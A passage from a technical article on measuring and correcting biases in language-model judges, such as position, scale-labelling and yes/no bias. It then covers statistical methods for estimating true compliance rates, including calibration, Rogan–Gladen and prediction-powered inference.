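| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 20.6% | 25.1% |

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first level in the list, while Google's Gemma-3-27B favoured the last. Xu and colleagues say the direction of the bias depends on the model and stays the same across datasets. That holds for these two judges, but Gemma-3-12B leaned toward the last level on summaries and the first on chatbot replies.

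They also tried a scale with two levels, which is the closest of their experiments to a choice between "complies" and "violates". With two levels, their measure of bias, Cramér's V, equals the difference between the shares of answers that went to each place in the list. Averaged over the datasets, it ranged from 0.035 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.172 for Gemma-3-27B. A difference of 0.172 means the judge picked one place about 59% of the time and the other 41%. Five of the six judges had a stronger bias with two levels than with five, so a simple pass-or-fail list doesn't avoid the problem.

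The layout of the list doesn't seem to cause the bias, which grew by about a fifth when Xu and colleagues wrote the same levels as running prose. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B's bias fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

The order of replies can also change which one wins. For each request, Xu and colleagues ranked four replies by average score over ten orders and compared this with the ranking from one fixed order. The top reply changed on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and dataset. These figures probably overstate the effect of position, since averaging over different orders also produces finer scores and can break ties that remain when one prompt is run repeatedly. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall preference for any position, yet its top reply changed on 21% to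 38% of requests.

### The order of criteria

Judges often check several criteria in one prompt. Xu and colleagues tested each criterion in every position in the list, keeping the texts and the scale the same. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score.

On a five-point scale, a criterion's score differed by an average of 0.21 to 0.53 points between its best and worst positions, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on news summaries. With a pass mark of 3, a shift of that size could change the verdict on many borderline texts.

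A judge that passes one order test may fail the other. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias from the order of score levels, but moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.54 points.

Position may also matter when a prompt lists many rules. Liao and colleagues showed that judges found fewer violations of most rules when the list was long. To test whether a rule's position contributes to this, a tester can put the dosing rule at the top, middle and end of the list and compare how often the judge finds a violation.

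### Changing the labels of a scale

Some tests change the names of the levels instead of their order. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They started with a list of scores from 1 to 5, then reversed or shuffled it, or replaced the digits with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model responses with human ratings.

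| Judge | Order reversed | Order shuffled | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Most changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score after the order was reversed, it moved it by an average of 1.2 points.

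Reversing the list can change scores without making them worse. It changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their rank correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending lists, for some judges, though the gains are small and differ between judges and datasets.

The study also didn't measure how often scores change when the same prompt is repeated. It used the least random setting, but that doesn't guarantee identical scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, which used the same responses and setting, judges changed 3% to 19% of their scores when the same prompt was repeated. The judges were different, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from those in the table, but some of the changes in the table are probably noise.

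### Reversing the meaning of the numbers

One developer may use 5 for "fully complies" and another may use it for "severe violation". A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict under both scales. A judge that tends to give high numbers will be lenient under the first scale and strict under the second.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested whether judges follow the descriptions when the numbering runs the other way. Its results on news summaries show why the repeat-run baseline matters:

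| Judge | Agreement between the two numberings | Agreement between identical runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 have similar raw agreement, but Gemma is more sensitive to the numbering. It nearly always repeats its own scores when the prompt stays the same, so the new numbering must have caused most of its changes. GPT-5.4 changes many scores even when the prompt stays the same. GPT-OSS-120B has lower raw agreement than Gemma but is less sensitive to the numbering.

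Across the seven judges and five test sets, the difference exceeded 0.02 in 30 of 35 cases. The largest difference was 0.33, for Gemma-4-31B on a ten-point scale. A ten-point scale leaves more room for small disagreements than a five-point scale, so that figure isn't comparable with the five-point results.

The reversal doesn't fully separate a preference for certain numbers from a preference for certain positions. For BiGGen Bench, the researchers kept the scores and swapped the descriptions attached to them. If the prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 both times, the description of the best level moved from the end of the list to the beginning. A judge that favours the last item would then change its score even without a preference for high numbers. Separating the two would require reversing the numbering and the print order independently, as in the crossed design for "yes" and "no".

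The kind of criterion may also matter. For six of the seven judges, the numbering had the least effect on judgments of whether a summary was consistent with its source, and more effect on judgments of whether it was coherent or relevant. The paper suggests that judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against something in the prompt. If so, judgments under "Do not name a dose" should change less with the numbering than judgments under "Do not give individual medical advice". But safety was the second most affected capability on BiGGen Bench, although its criteria were fairly explicit, so a clearly written rule still needs testing under both numberings.

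## Correcting individual verdicts

Once a tester has measured a judge's biases, the developer can try to correct each verdict before acting on it. Some corrections need only extra calls to the judge, and these cancel biases that depend on the form of the question. They don't fix a threshold for compliance that is too low, because correcting that requires labelled texts.

### Averaging over forms of the question

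Suppose a reply's content puts the log-odds of "complies" at 0.5, and the judge has a pull of 1.0 toward "yes". Asked whether the reply complies, the judge reaches 1.5, a probability of 0.82. Asked whether the reply violates the rule, it reaches −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 in favour of "yes". The log-odds of "complies" are then −0.5, and the probability is 0.38. The developer can combine the two answers in several ways:

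| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Average the probabilities | (0.82 + 0.38)/2 | 0.60 |
| Compare the written verdicts | "Complies" and "violates" | Tie |

The pull cancels exactly in the average log-odds, so 0.62 is the probability the judge would give without the pull. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a value on the same side of 0.5 but closer to it, and with a pull of 3.0 that value would be only 0.52. The difference matters when the developer uses a cut-off other than 0.5 or uses the probability as a training reward.

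Two calls, one for each question, are enough to cancel every kind of bias toward "yes". If both prompts end with "Yes or No", a bias toward the first option favours "yes" in both, so it cancels along with the bias toward the word itself. Using all four combinations of question and option order doubles the number of calls again and helps only if the order effect differs between the two questions.

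Averaging over the two questions assumes that the bias is equally strong under both and that the judge understands both. A tester should compute Youden's J separately for each question before averaging, because including a question that the judge misreads adds errors. In Huang's moral dilemmas, the stance averaged over opposite forms converged with the graded ratings and the free-text decisions, which is some evidence that averaging works on recent models.

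### Ties and abstention

Written verdicts on a reply contradict each other whenever the bias affects them more than the reply's content does. In the earlier batch of 200 replies, the judge passed 90 under both questions, failed 30 under both, and contradicted itself on 80. The pass rate is 45% if the developer fails all 80 and 85% if the developer passes them.

A rule for ties therefore implicitly sets a threshold. With a pull of 1.0, failing every tie means a reply passes only if its content value is above 1.0, so the reply at 0.5 fails. Sending ties to a person avoids this choice and uses human time only on close cases, but 80 ties in 200 may be more than a team can read.

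When a model compares two texts, developers commonly show it each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, using 400 human-rated comparisons from MT-Bench. Showing both orders raised the agreement of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the human ratings by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Adding a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the two-order method raised agreement over the baseline by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step reasoning alone, in a single call, raised it by 7.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

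Some of the gain may come from ties. The human ratings include ties, so a judge that rarely declares one can improve by declaring more. Soumik reports negligible position bias (0.04 or less) in all five judges, but he measured it on pairs of identical replies. These are easy to judge as ties, so the bias is probably larger when the replies differ.

### Calibration from token probabilities

Calibration needs only one call per text. The developer estimates the log-odds of "yes" that the judge would give without any relevant content, L₀, and subtracts it from the log-odds for each text:

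corrected L = L − L₀

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in 2021. It estimates L₀ by replacing the text with a filler. According to *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), the method averages each answer's probability over fillers such as "N/A" and an empty string, then divides the answer's probability on the real text by that average.

Suppose the judge gives P(yes) = 0.70 for the filler and 0.65 for the ibuprofen reply. Dividing the reply's probabilities by the filler's gives 0.65/0.70 = 0.93 for "yes" and 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 for "no". Rescaling these to add up to one gives "yes" a probability of 0.93/(0.93 + 1.17) = 0.44, so the verdict changes from "complies" to "violates". In log-odds, the same calculation is 0.62 − 0.85 = −0.23.

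Other methods differ mainly in where L₀ comes from:

| Method | Source of L₀ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Prompts with a filler in place of the text | The filler may really comply or violate |
| Batch calibration | Average over a batch of unlabelled texts | The batch may not be balanced |
| Bhatt and Ivanova's correction | Average over a labelled set, half "yes" and half "no" | It needs labels for each setting |
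| PriDe | A sample of questions with the options rearranged | The bias may vary between texts |

#### Why a filler may not stand for a real text

"N/A" contains no dosing advice, so it complies with the dosing rule, and an unbiased judge should answer "yes". Contextual calibration would treat that correct answer as a bias and make the judge too severe. "N/A" breaks a rule that requires something, such as "Always refer the user to a pharmacist", so the correction would make the judge too lenient. Removing the rule from the prompt as well avoids this problem but makes the prompt even less like a real case.

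In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with no question in the prompt, then used them to correct the answers of 16 open models on two sets of factual questions. The correction changed the bias by between −56% and −208%, where −100% would have removed it exactly. It therefore left nearly half of the bias in one setting and produced a bias of about the original size in the opposite direction in another. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the correction lowered accuracy by a relative 13% on one question set and 6% on the other.

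The second correction used real questions from the same set, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. It reduced the bias by 91% to 106% and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7%.

#### Why the balance of the batch matters

Batch calibration (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also uses real texts but needs no labels. It assumes that an unbiased judge would lean equally toward both answers on average, which is false when the texts come from a chatbot that usually follows the rule.

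Suppose an unbiased judge puts complying texts at log-odds around 2 and violating texts around −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 90% of the batch complies, the average is 1.6. Subtracting that average from every score would fail every text below 1.6, including 34% of the complying texts, compared with 2% without the correction.

PriDe (Chujie Zheng and colleagues, 2024) corrects answers without needing a balanced batch. It reorders the options in a small sample of multiple-choice questions, which changes the letter of each answer but not its content, and so shows how strongly the model favours each letter. It then subtracts that bias from the answers to the remaining questions. In *RBCorr*, a version of PriDe that needed 15% more computation reduced bias in Llama 2 models by about as much as the labelled correction.

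A developer could apply the same idea to "yes" and "no" by asking both the compliance and the violation question about a sample of texts and measuring the average pull toward one answer. The developer could then ask only one question about each remaining text and subtract that average from the answer. The pull may not be constant, so this correction, like Huang's fitted curve, should be more reliable for a batch than for any one reply.

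#### Results on newer models

*RBCorr* compared the methods on several types of question. The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy on yes/no questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The prompts contained two worked examples.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
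| Properties of things | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday situations | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The same model without instruction training gained far more, up to 28.9 points. Judges are normally instruction-trained, so their gains will probably be closer to the smaller ones. RBCorr needed about 100 labelled questions to give stable results.

Bhatt and Ivanova found that their corrections seldom worked outside the setting where they had estimated them. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 22% of transfers to another set of questions succeeded, and only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. A developer who changes the judge or the prompt should estimate the correction again.

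The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and none of the tests used a written rule. Large yes/no biases have persisted since then. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no", and suggests that calibration can often remove these biases.

In statistics, calibration also means that 80% of the texts given a probability of 0.80 comply. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds value by the same number. It can make a judge less overconfident, but it never moves a text across 0.5, so it can't remove a pull toward "yes". *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) got better results with Venn–Abers predictors, which learn from labelled examples how often each score is correct. This took a labelled set a quarter as large as the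 test set, which the paper acknowledges may be too much in some applications.

### When the probabilities are hidden

When the developer has to estimate probabilities by counting answers over repeated runs, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest sampling at a high temperature (with more randomness), but warn that this may be less precise. For a text with P(yes) = 0.65, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.47 with 20 runs and 0.21 with 100. Asking both questions a few times each and averaging the pass rates usually takes fewer runs.

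Repetition helps little if the judge reasons before it answers and gives the same answer every time. In that case the developer can ask for a graded score, although scores have their own biases.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes adding a warning about a specific bias to the judge's prompt, or having the judge check its first verdict for bias and then reconsider. Neither method needs labels or probabilities. However, the warning doesn't include the size of the bias, so the judge may overcorrect. The developer should repeat the flip test or the swap test with the warning in place.

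A developer using an open model can also change the judge itself, for instance by training it to be consistent. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied four small models that answered "no" too often in reasoning tasks. Attention heads control which earlier words influence the next one, and the researchers looked for heads that put more weight on "No" in the instructions than on "Yes". They found largely the same heads across mathematics, logic and general questions.

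Yu and colleagues then trained those heads on questions where the model knew the answer but had wrongly said "no". To avoid creating a bias toward "yes", they stopped when the heads' preference for "No" fell to the lowest level seen on questions the model had answered correctly. The training narrowed the gap between precision and recall while preserving or improving accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it doesn't address a judge that passes too much text.

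### Moving the threshold

A developer with labelled texts can use them to choose the log-odds at which a text passes, which is the most direct correction for leniency. This threshold also corrects for a constant bias toward "yes", because that bias shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, but only while the question's wording stays the same.

The increase in specificity comes with a loss of sensitivity. The table uses the same judge as before, with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, and the same 1,000 texts, of which 75 are violations. It again assumes that the judge's log-odds follow bell curves of equal width.

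| Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Complying texts failed | Violations passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 37 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 93 | 44 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 185 | 31 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 278 | 22 |

The last row has the highest J, but compared with the first row, it catches 34 more violations and fails 241 more complying texts. If a missed violation is as bad as three false alarms, the original threshold is the best of the four. If it is as bad as ten, the third row is best. The best threshold therefore depends on how common and how serious violations are, and choosing a threshold by maximising J ignores both.

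The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled set and measure its error rates on another, because a threshold chosen to fit a small sample will look better on that sample than on new texts.

### Several judges

When judges give only written verdicts, the number of judges that reject a text can serve as a score. Jain and colleagues tried this with the 14 judges in their programming study. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. They then marked a comment invalid if at least four judges rejected it. This "minority veto" caught 30.9% and still recognised 95.5% of the valid comments.

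The veto was also less affected by missing data, because it counts only explicit rejections. Almost 10% of the judges' outputs had no usable label. But the veto takes 14 calls per text, and choosing four as the threshold required labelled comments.

Most of the improvement over a majority vote comes from the lower threshold. If a single judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 adjusted its threshold until its sensitivity fell to 0.955, its specificity would rise to about 0.27, not far below the veto's 0.31. Independent judges would have done much better, but the real judges tended to make the same mistakes. If each of 14 judges independently caught 25% of the invalid comments and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid ones, a four-vote veto would catch 48% of the invalid comments and wrongly reject only 0.2% of the valid ones.

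Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3 judges vote several times on each LLMBar pair and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972. With K votes and correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent votes is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. MiniMax judges had a lower correlation, 0.664 to 0.706, but five of their votes are still equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. Juries of different models also did worse than expected if their votes were independent.

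A majority vote would remove only noise, even if the votes were independent. If a judge passes a certain violation in 73% of runs, a majority of five independent runs would pass it 87% of the time, so voting would make the wrong verdict more common.

### What a judge's own comparisons cannot reveal

Some biases depend on the text being judged rather than on how the question is asked. For example, a judge may prefer long replies wherever they appear in the prompt. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that no number of comparisons by the judge can distinguish such a preference from a real difference in quality.

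In their model, each reply has an unknown quality q and a visible feature x, such as 1 for an elaborate reply and 0 for a terse one. The judge adds c for elaboration and h for the first place:

log-odds of X when X comes first = (q_X − q_Y) + c(x_X − x_Y) + h

Swapping the replies reverses the first two terms but not h, so comparing the two orders reveals the position bias. But q and c can't be estimated separately, because raising the quality of every elaborate reply by some amount and lowering c by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged.

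Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate reply to a terse one by 1.0 after the position bias is removed. The elaborate reply may be better by 1.0, with no bias toward elaborate replies. The two replies may be equally good, with a bias of 1.0. Or the elaborate reply may be worse by 1.0, with a bias of 2.0. Comparing them with more replies doesn't help, because the same adjustment to quality and bias fits those comparisons too.

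Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c never made the data less likely once the qualities had adjusted, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical programs still return a "debiased" score because they assume something about c and q, usually that quality is unrelated to length. The program then treats any advantage of longer replies as bias. This works when the assumption is true. On answers that the researchers had padded with empty elaboration, Llama-3.1-8B found 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. Voting over both orders didn't help on this task, since it removes only position bias.

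On news summaries, where people do rate longer summaries higher, the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. It was also usually unnecessary for stronger judges, because most of them already found all of the best answers in the padded set.

The argument also applies to verdicts on single texts. A developer can detect a judge's bias toward "yes" by asking the opposite question about the same text. But a lenient standard for compliance raises the log-odds of "complies" for every form of the question, just as more compliant texts would, so the developer can't detect it from the judge's answers alone.

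#### Two ways around the limit

The developer can write the same content in two versions, one terse and one elaborate. Both versions have the same q, so comparing them shows c directly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that c can be measured this way, and that more pairs make the estimate more precise. For a compliance judge, the edit must not affect whether the text follows the rule. Under the dosing rule, the developer could safely add a sentence about resting a sore back, but not one about the maximum daily dose.

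Soumik used this kind of pair to test the effect of formatting. Four of his five judges preferred text with markdown to plain text with the same content in 73% to 97% of pairs. Two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on the same 30 pairs. Swapping the order of the replies wouldn't remove the judges' preference.

The alternative is to collect a few trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger judge, and apply the length correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. But it also allowed only 34% of useful corrections with ten comparisons and 59% with 40.

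Human labels can correct several biases at once. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's probabilities until they are right on average within many overlapping groups of comparisons, such as those in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family. The paper reports lower calibration error and better predictions of human preferences. It also reports improvements in groups the researchers hadn't specified.

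### DIAL

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine many model comparisons with a few human ones in *DIAL*. They first estimate a separate position bias for each judge, along with the scores that the judge gives to the items it compares. This doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three log-odds add up to

(s_A − s_B + h) + (s_B − s_C + h) + (s_C − s_A + h) = 3h

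The scores cancel, so whatever remains is position bias.

Cai and colleagues fit scores instead of averaging the probabilities from the two orders, because the averages are not consistent with each other. Suppose A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and h = 2. The averaged probability for A against B is 0.61, or log-odds of 0.45, and the same holds for B against C. Adding the two log-odds gives 0.90 for A against C, but the averaged probability for that pair gives 1.05.

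The next step finds the preferences that the judges share, then uses human comparisons to estimate how closely people follow them. Ranking 20 chatbots from human data alone requires estimating 19 differences in score. If people share the judges' consensus, only one number has to be estimated from the human data, which is how strongly people hold those preferences. The expected error from the limited human sample is then about 19 times smaller.

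This shortcut multiplies the judges' scores by one positive number, which doesn't change their ranking, so if all the judges overrate long replies, the ranking will still place those replies too high. The adaptive version of DIAL therefore lets the human comparisons change the shared scores as well. It sets the judges' weight by estimating how well each possible weight would predict human comparisons left out of the fit.

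Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and over 410,000 verdicts on three sets of human preferences. When 95% of the pairs appeared in only one order, a method that ignored order became much less accurate, while DIAL remained stable. On the set with 20 chatbots, it took 800 human comparisons before a ranking could be computed from them alone in every test, but DIAL gave good rankings with fewer. When the researchers limited the model verdicts to 2,000, adding human comparisons barely improved the fixed version but kept improving the adaptive one.

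DIAL ranks replies, and the top-ranked reply may still violate the rule. To use the scores to judge compliance, a developer would also need labelled texts to set a passing score.

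## Correcting a reported compliance rate

A developer often needs only the share of replies that comply with the rule. This share is easier to correct than the individual verdicts, because correcting it requires knowing how many errors the judge makes but not which verdicts are wrong.

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 reports 87.6% compliance for 1,000 replies of which 600 comply. Its verdicts don't show which 300 of the 876 passed replies are violations. But with these error rates, a reported rate of 87.6% corresponds to only one true rate, 60%.

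### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let t be the true compliance rate, r the rate that the judge reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge passes a share Se of the complying texts and a share 1 − Sp of the violating ones, so

r = t × Se + (1 − t)(1 − Sp) = t × J + 1 − Sp

Solving for t gives

t = (r + Sp − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. For the judge above,

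t = (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

The reported rate exceeds the true rate only when the true rate is below (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)), the quantity w used earlier to compare lenient judges. Here w is 0.95. If 98% of replies comply, the reported rate is too low (95.6%) even with this very lenient judge, because there are few violations to miss and many complying replies to reject by mistake.

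### How small errors grow

This judge's reported compliance rate is 75% if every reply violates the rule and 96% if every reply complies. The correction rescales this 21-point range to 100 points, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of 1/0.21, or nearly five points, in the corrected rate.

One point of error in the measured specificity moves the corrected rate by only about two points, but the measured specificity can easily be off by several points:

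| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5% |
| 0.25 (true value) | 60.0% |
| 0.30 | 67.7% |

Measuring a specificity of 0.25 to within five points takes about 290 violating texts, so even a fairly careful test leaves this spread.

The formula can also give impossible results, such as correcting a reported rate of 74% to −5%. Replacing a negative result with zero brings it into the possible range, but a value far outside that range suggests that the error rates don't apply to this batch.

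### The confidence interval

The interval has to include the uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the reported rate. If the judge reads n unlabelled texts, and people have labelled m₁ complying and m₀ violating texts, the approximate standard error is

SE = (1/J) × √( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ )

Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula. To make it more reliable with small samples, they add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the counts behind the reported rate. They also shift the interval's centre slightly. In 10,000 simulated runs with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the errors cancelled out.

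With 1,000 judged replies and 290 labelled texts of each kind, the example gives 60% plus or minus 15 points. Judging a million replies would narrow the margin only to about 11.5 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

#### Dividing the labels between complying and violating texts

Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten texts of each kind first, to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels so that

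m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √( (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se) )

They derive this rule for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. In their simulations it shortened the intervals even for a specificity of 0.7, but it doesn't suit the very lenient judge here. It would assign 220 of the 580 labels to violating texts and 360 to complying ones, which widens the interval to 15.7 points either side. Minimising the standard error directly gives a split of 345 to 235 and an interval of 14.9 points either side. An even split is nearly as good and is safer when the judge is weak.

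#### When human labels alone do better

The developer could also ignore the judge, label 580 randomly chosen replies and report the share that complies. The interval would extend only 4 points on either side of 60%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than a rate estimated directly from the same number of human labels. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can read an unlimited number of texts. If sensitivity and specificity are below 0.85, the corrected rate is not more precise at any compliance rate. If 90% of texts comply, both must be at least 0.93 for the corrected rate to be more precise. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier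 set of comparisons.

For most current judges, the Rogan–Gladen correction makes sense only if the developer can reuse the labels. A developer who monitors a chatbot every day could measure the error rates once and correct every later report without labelling anything new, but this reuse is also how the correction most easily goes wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. People label a random sample of the batch, and the judge reads both the sample and the rest. The tuned version, PPI++, estimates the compliance rate as

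t = h + λ(r − r_L)

Here h is the share of the labelled texts that people found compliant, r_L is the share of those texts that the judge passed, and r is the share of unlabelled texts that it passed. The number λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. With λ = 0 the estimate is the human result alone, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI.

Suppose people find that 58% of the sample complies. The judge passes 86.6% of the sample and 87.6% of the remaining texts, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too few complying texts. With λ = 0.46, the estimate rises to 0.58 + 0.46 × 0.01, or 58.5%.

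The value of λ that gives the most precise estimate, with m labelled and n unlabelled texts, is

λ = n/(n + m) × t(1 − t)J / ( r(1 − r) )

A bad judge, with a J near zero, gets a λ near zero and so has almost no effect on the estimate. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so the same judge would make its estimate very unstable.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. The following intervals apply their formulas to the 0.96/0.25 judge, with 580 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of other texts for it to read:

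| Method | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.46) | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±12.1 points |

Rogan–Gladen does so badly because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the direct evidence that about 60% of those texts comply. Even with PPI++, this judge helps little. Unlimited verdicts from it improve the estimate about as much as 60 extra labels would.

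#### Simulations and real comparisons

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 texts, with 20 to 200 labelled in each set, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ intervals both contained the true rate about as often as they should, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were often wider than necessary. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, they were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

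The researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random 10% as labelled. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful even though the intervals are valid. The judges' raw verdicts gave narrow intervals, but these never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent.

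These results are strong evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with small samples and weak judges, but they don't show that adding a judge improved on human labels alone. By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a 90% interval 24 to 26 percentage points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals.

### When the labelled texts come from a different population

PPI++ requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the batch. A test set that is half violations because someone searched for them doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a sample from another chatbot.

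Suppose a developer labels replies from a chatbot with 60% compliance and then evaluates another with 92.5%. The judge's reported rate goes from 87.6% to 94.4%. With λ = 0.46, PPI++ estimates 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.068, or about 63%, nearly 30 points too low. Rogan–Gladen gives about 92%, because it uses error rates measured separately on complying and violating texts, which don't depend on how many of each there are. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that PPI was biased and Rogan–Gladen was not when the labelled set and the test set had different compliance rates.

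Rogan–Gladen still assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test set and the batch. That assumption fails if the batch contains different kinds of violations. In the quiz study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's specificity could be 92% or 66%, depending on the mix of wrong answers. If a judge has a sensitivity of 96%, and its specificity is 92% on the test set but 66% on a batch with a true compliance rate of 60%, it reports 71.2%. The formula then moves the estimate further from the true rate, to 71.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting within each group and then combining the results, which requires enough labels in every group.

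#### Rare violations at Pinterest

A more direct solution is for people to keep labelling a random sample of what the judge reads. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to posts that violate a policy. A language model labels a sample of each day's posts, and people check a random part of that sample. Popular posts count for more in this estimate, so error rates from a conveniently chosen test set could be wrong for it even if they were right for the average post.

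The paper counts a violation as the positive class, so what it calls sensitivity is called specificity here. It focuses mainly on judges that wrongly flag complying posts, the opposite of leniency. Suppose 99.9% of views go to complying posts, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of complying posts. It then reports a violation rate of 0.19%, almost twice the true 0.10%. When violations are this rare, the few wrongly flagged posts distort the reported rate far more than the missed violations do.

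Dobi and colleagues don't correct the published figure by default, to keep it simple. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the share of complying posts wrongly flagged reaches about a tenth of the reported violation rate, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

### When the judge treats two systems differently

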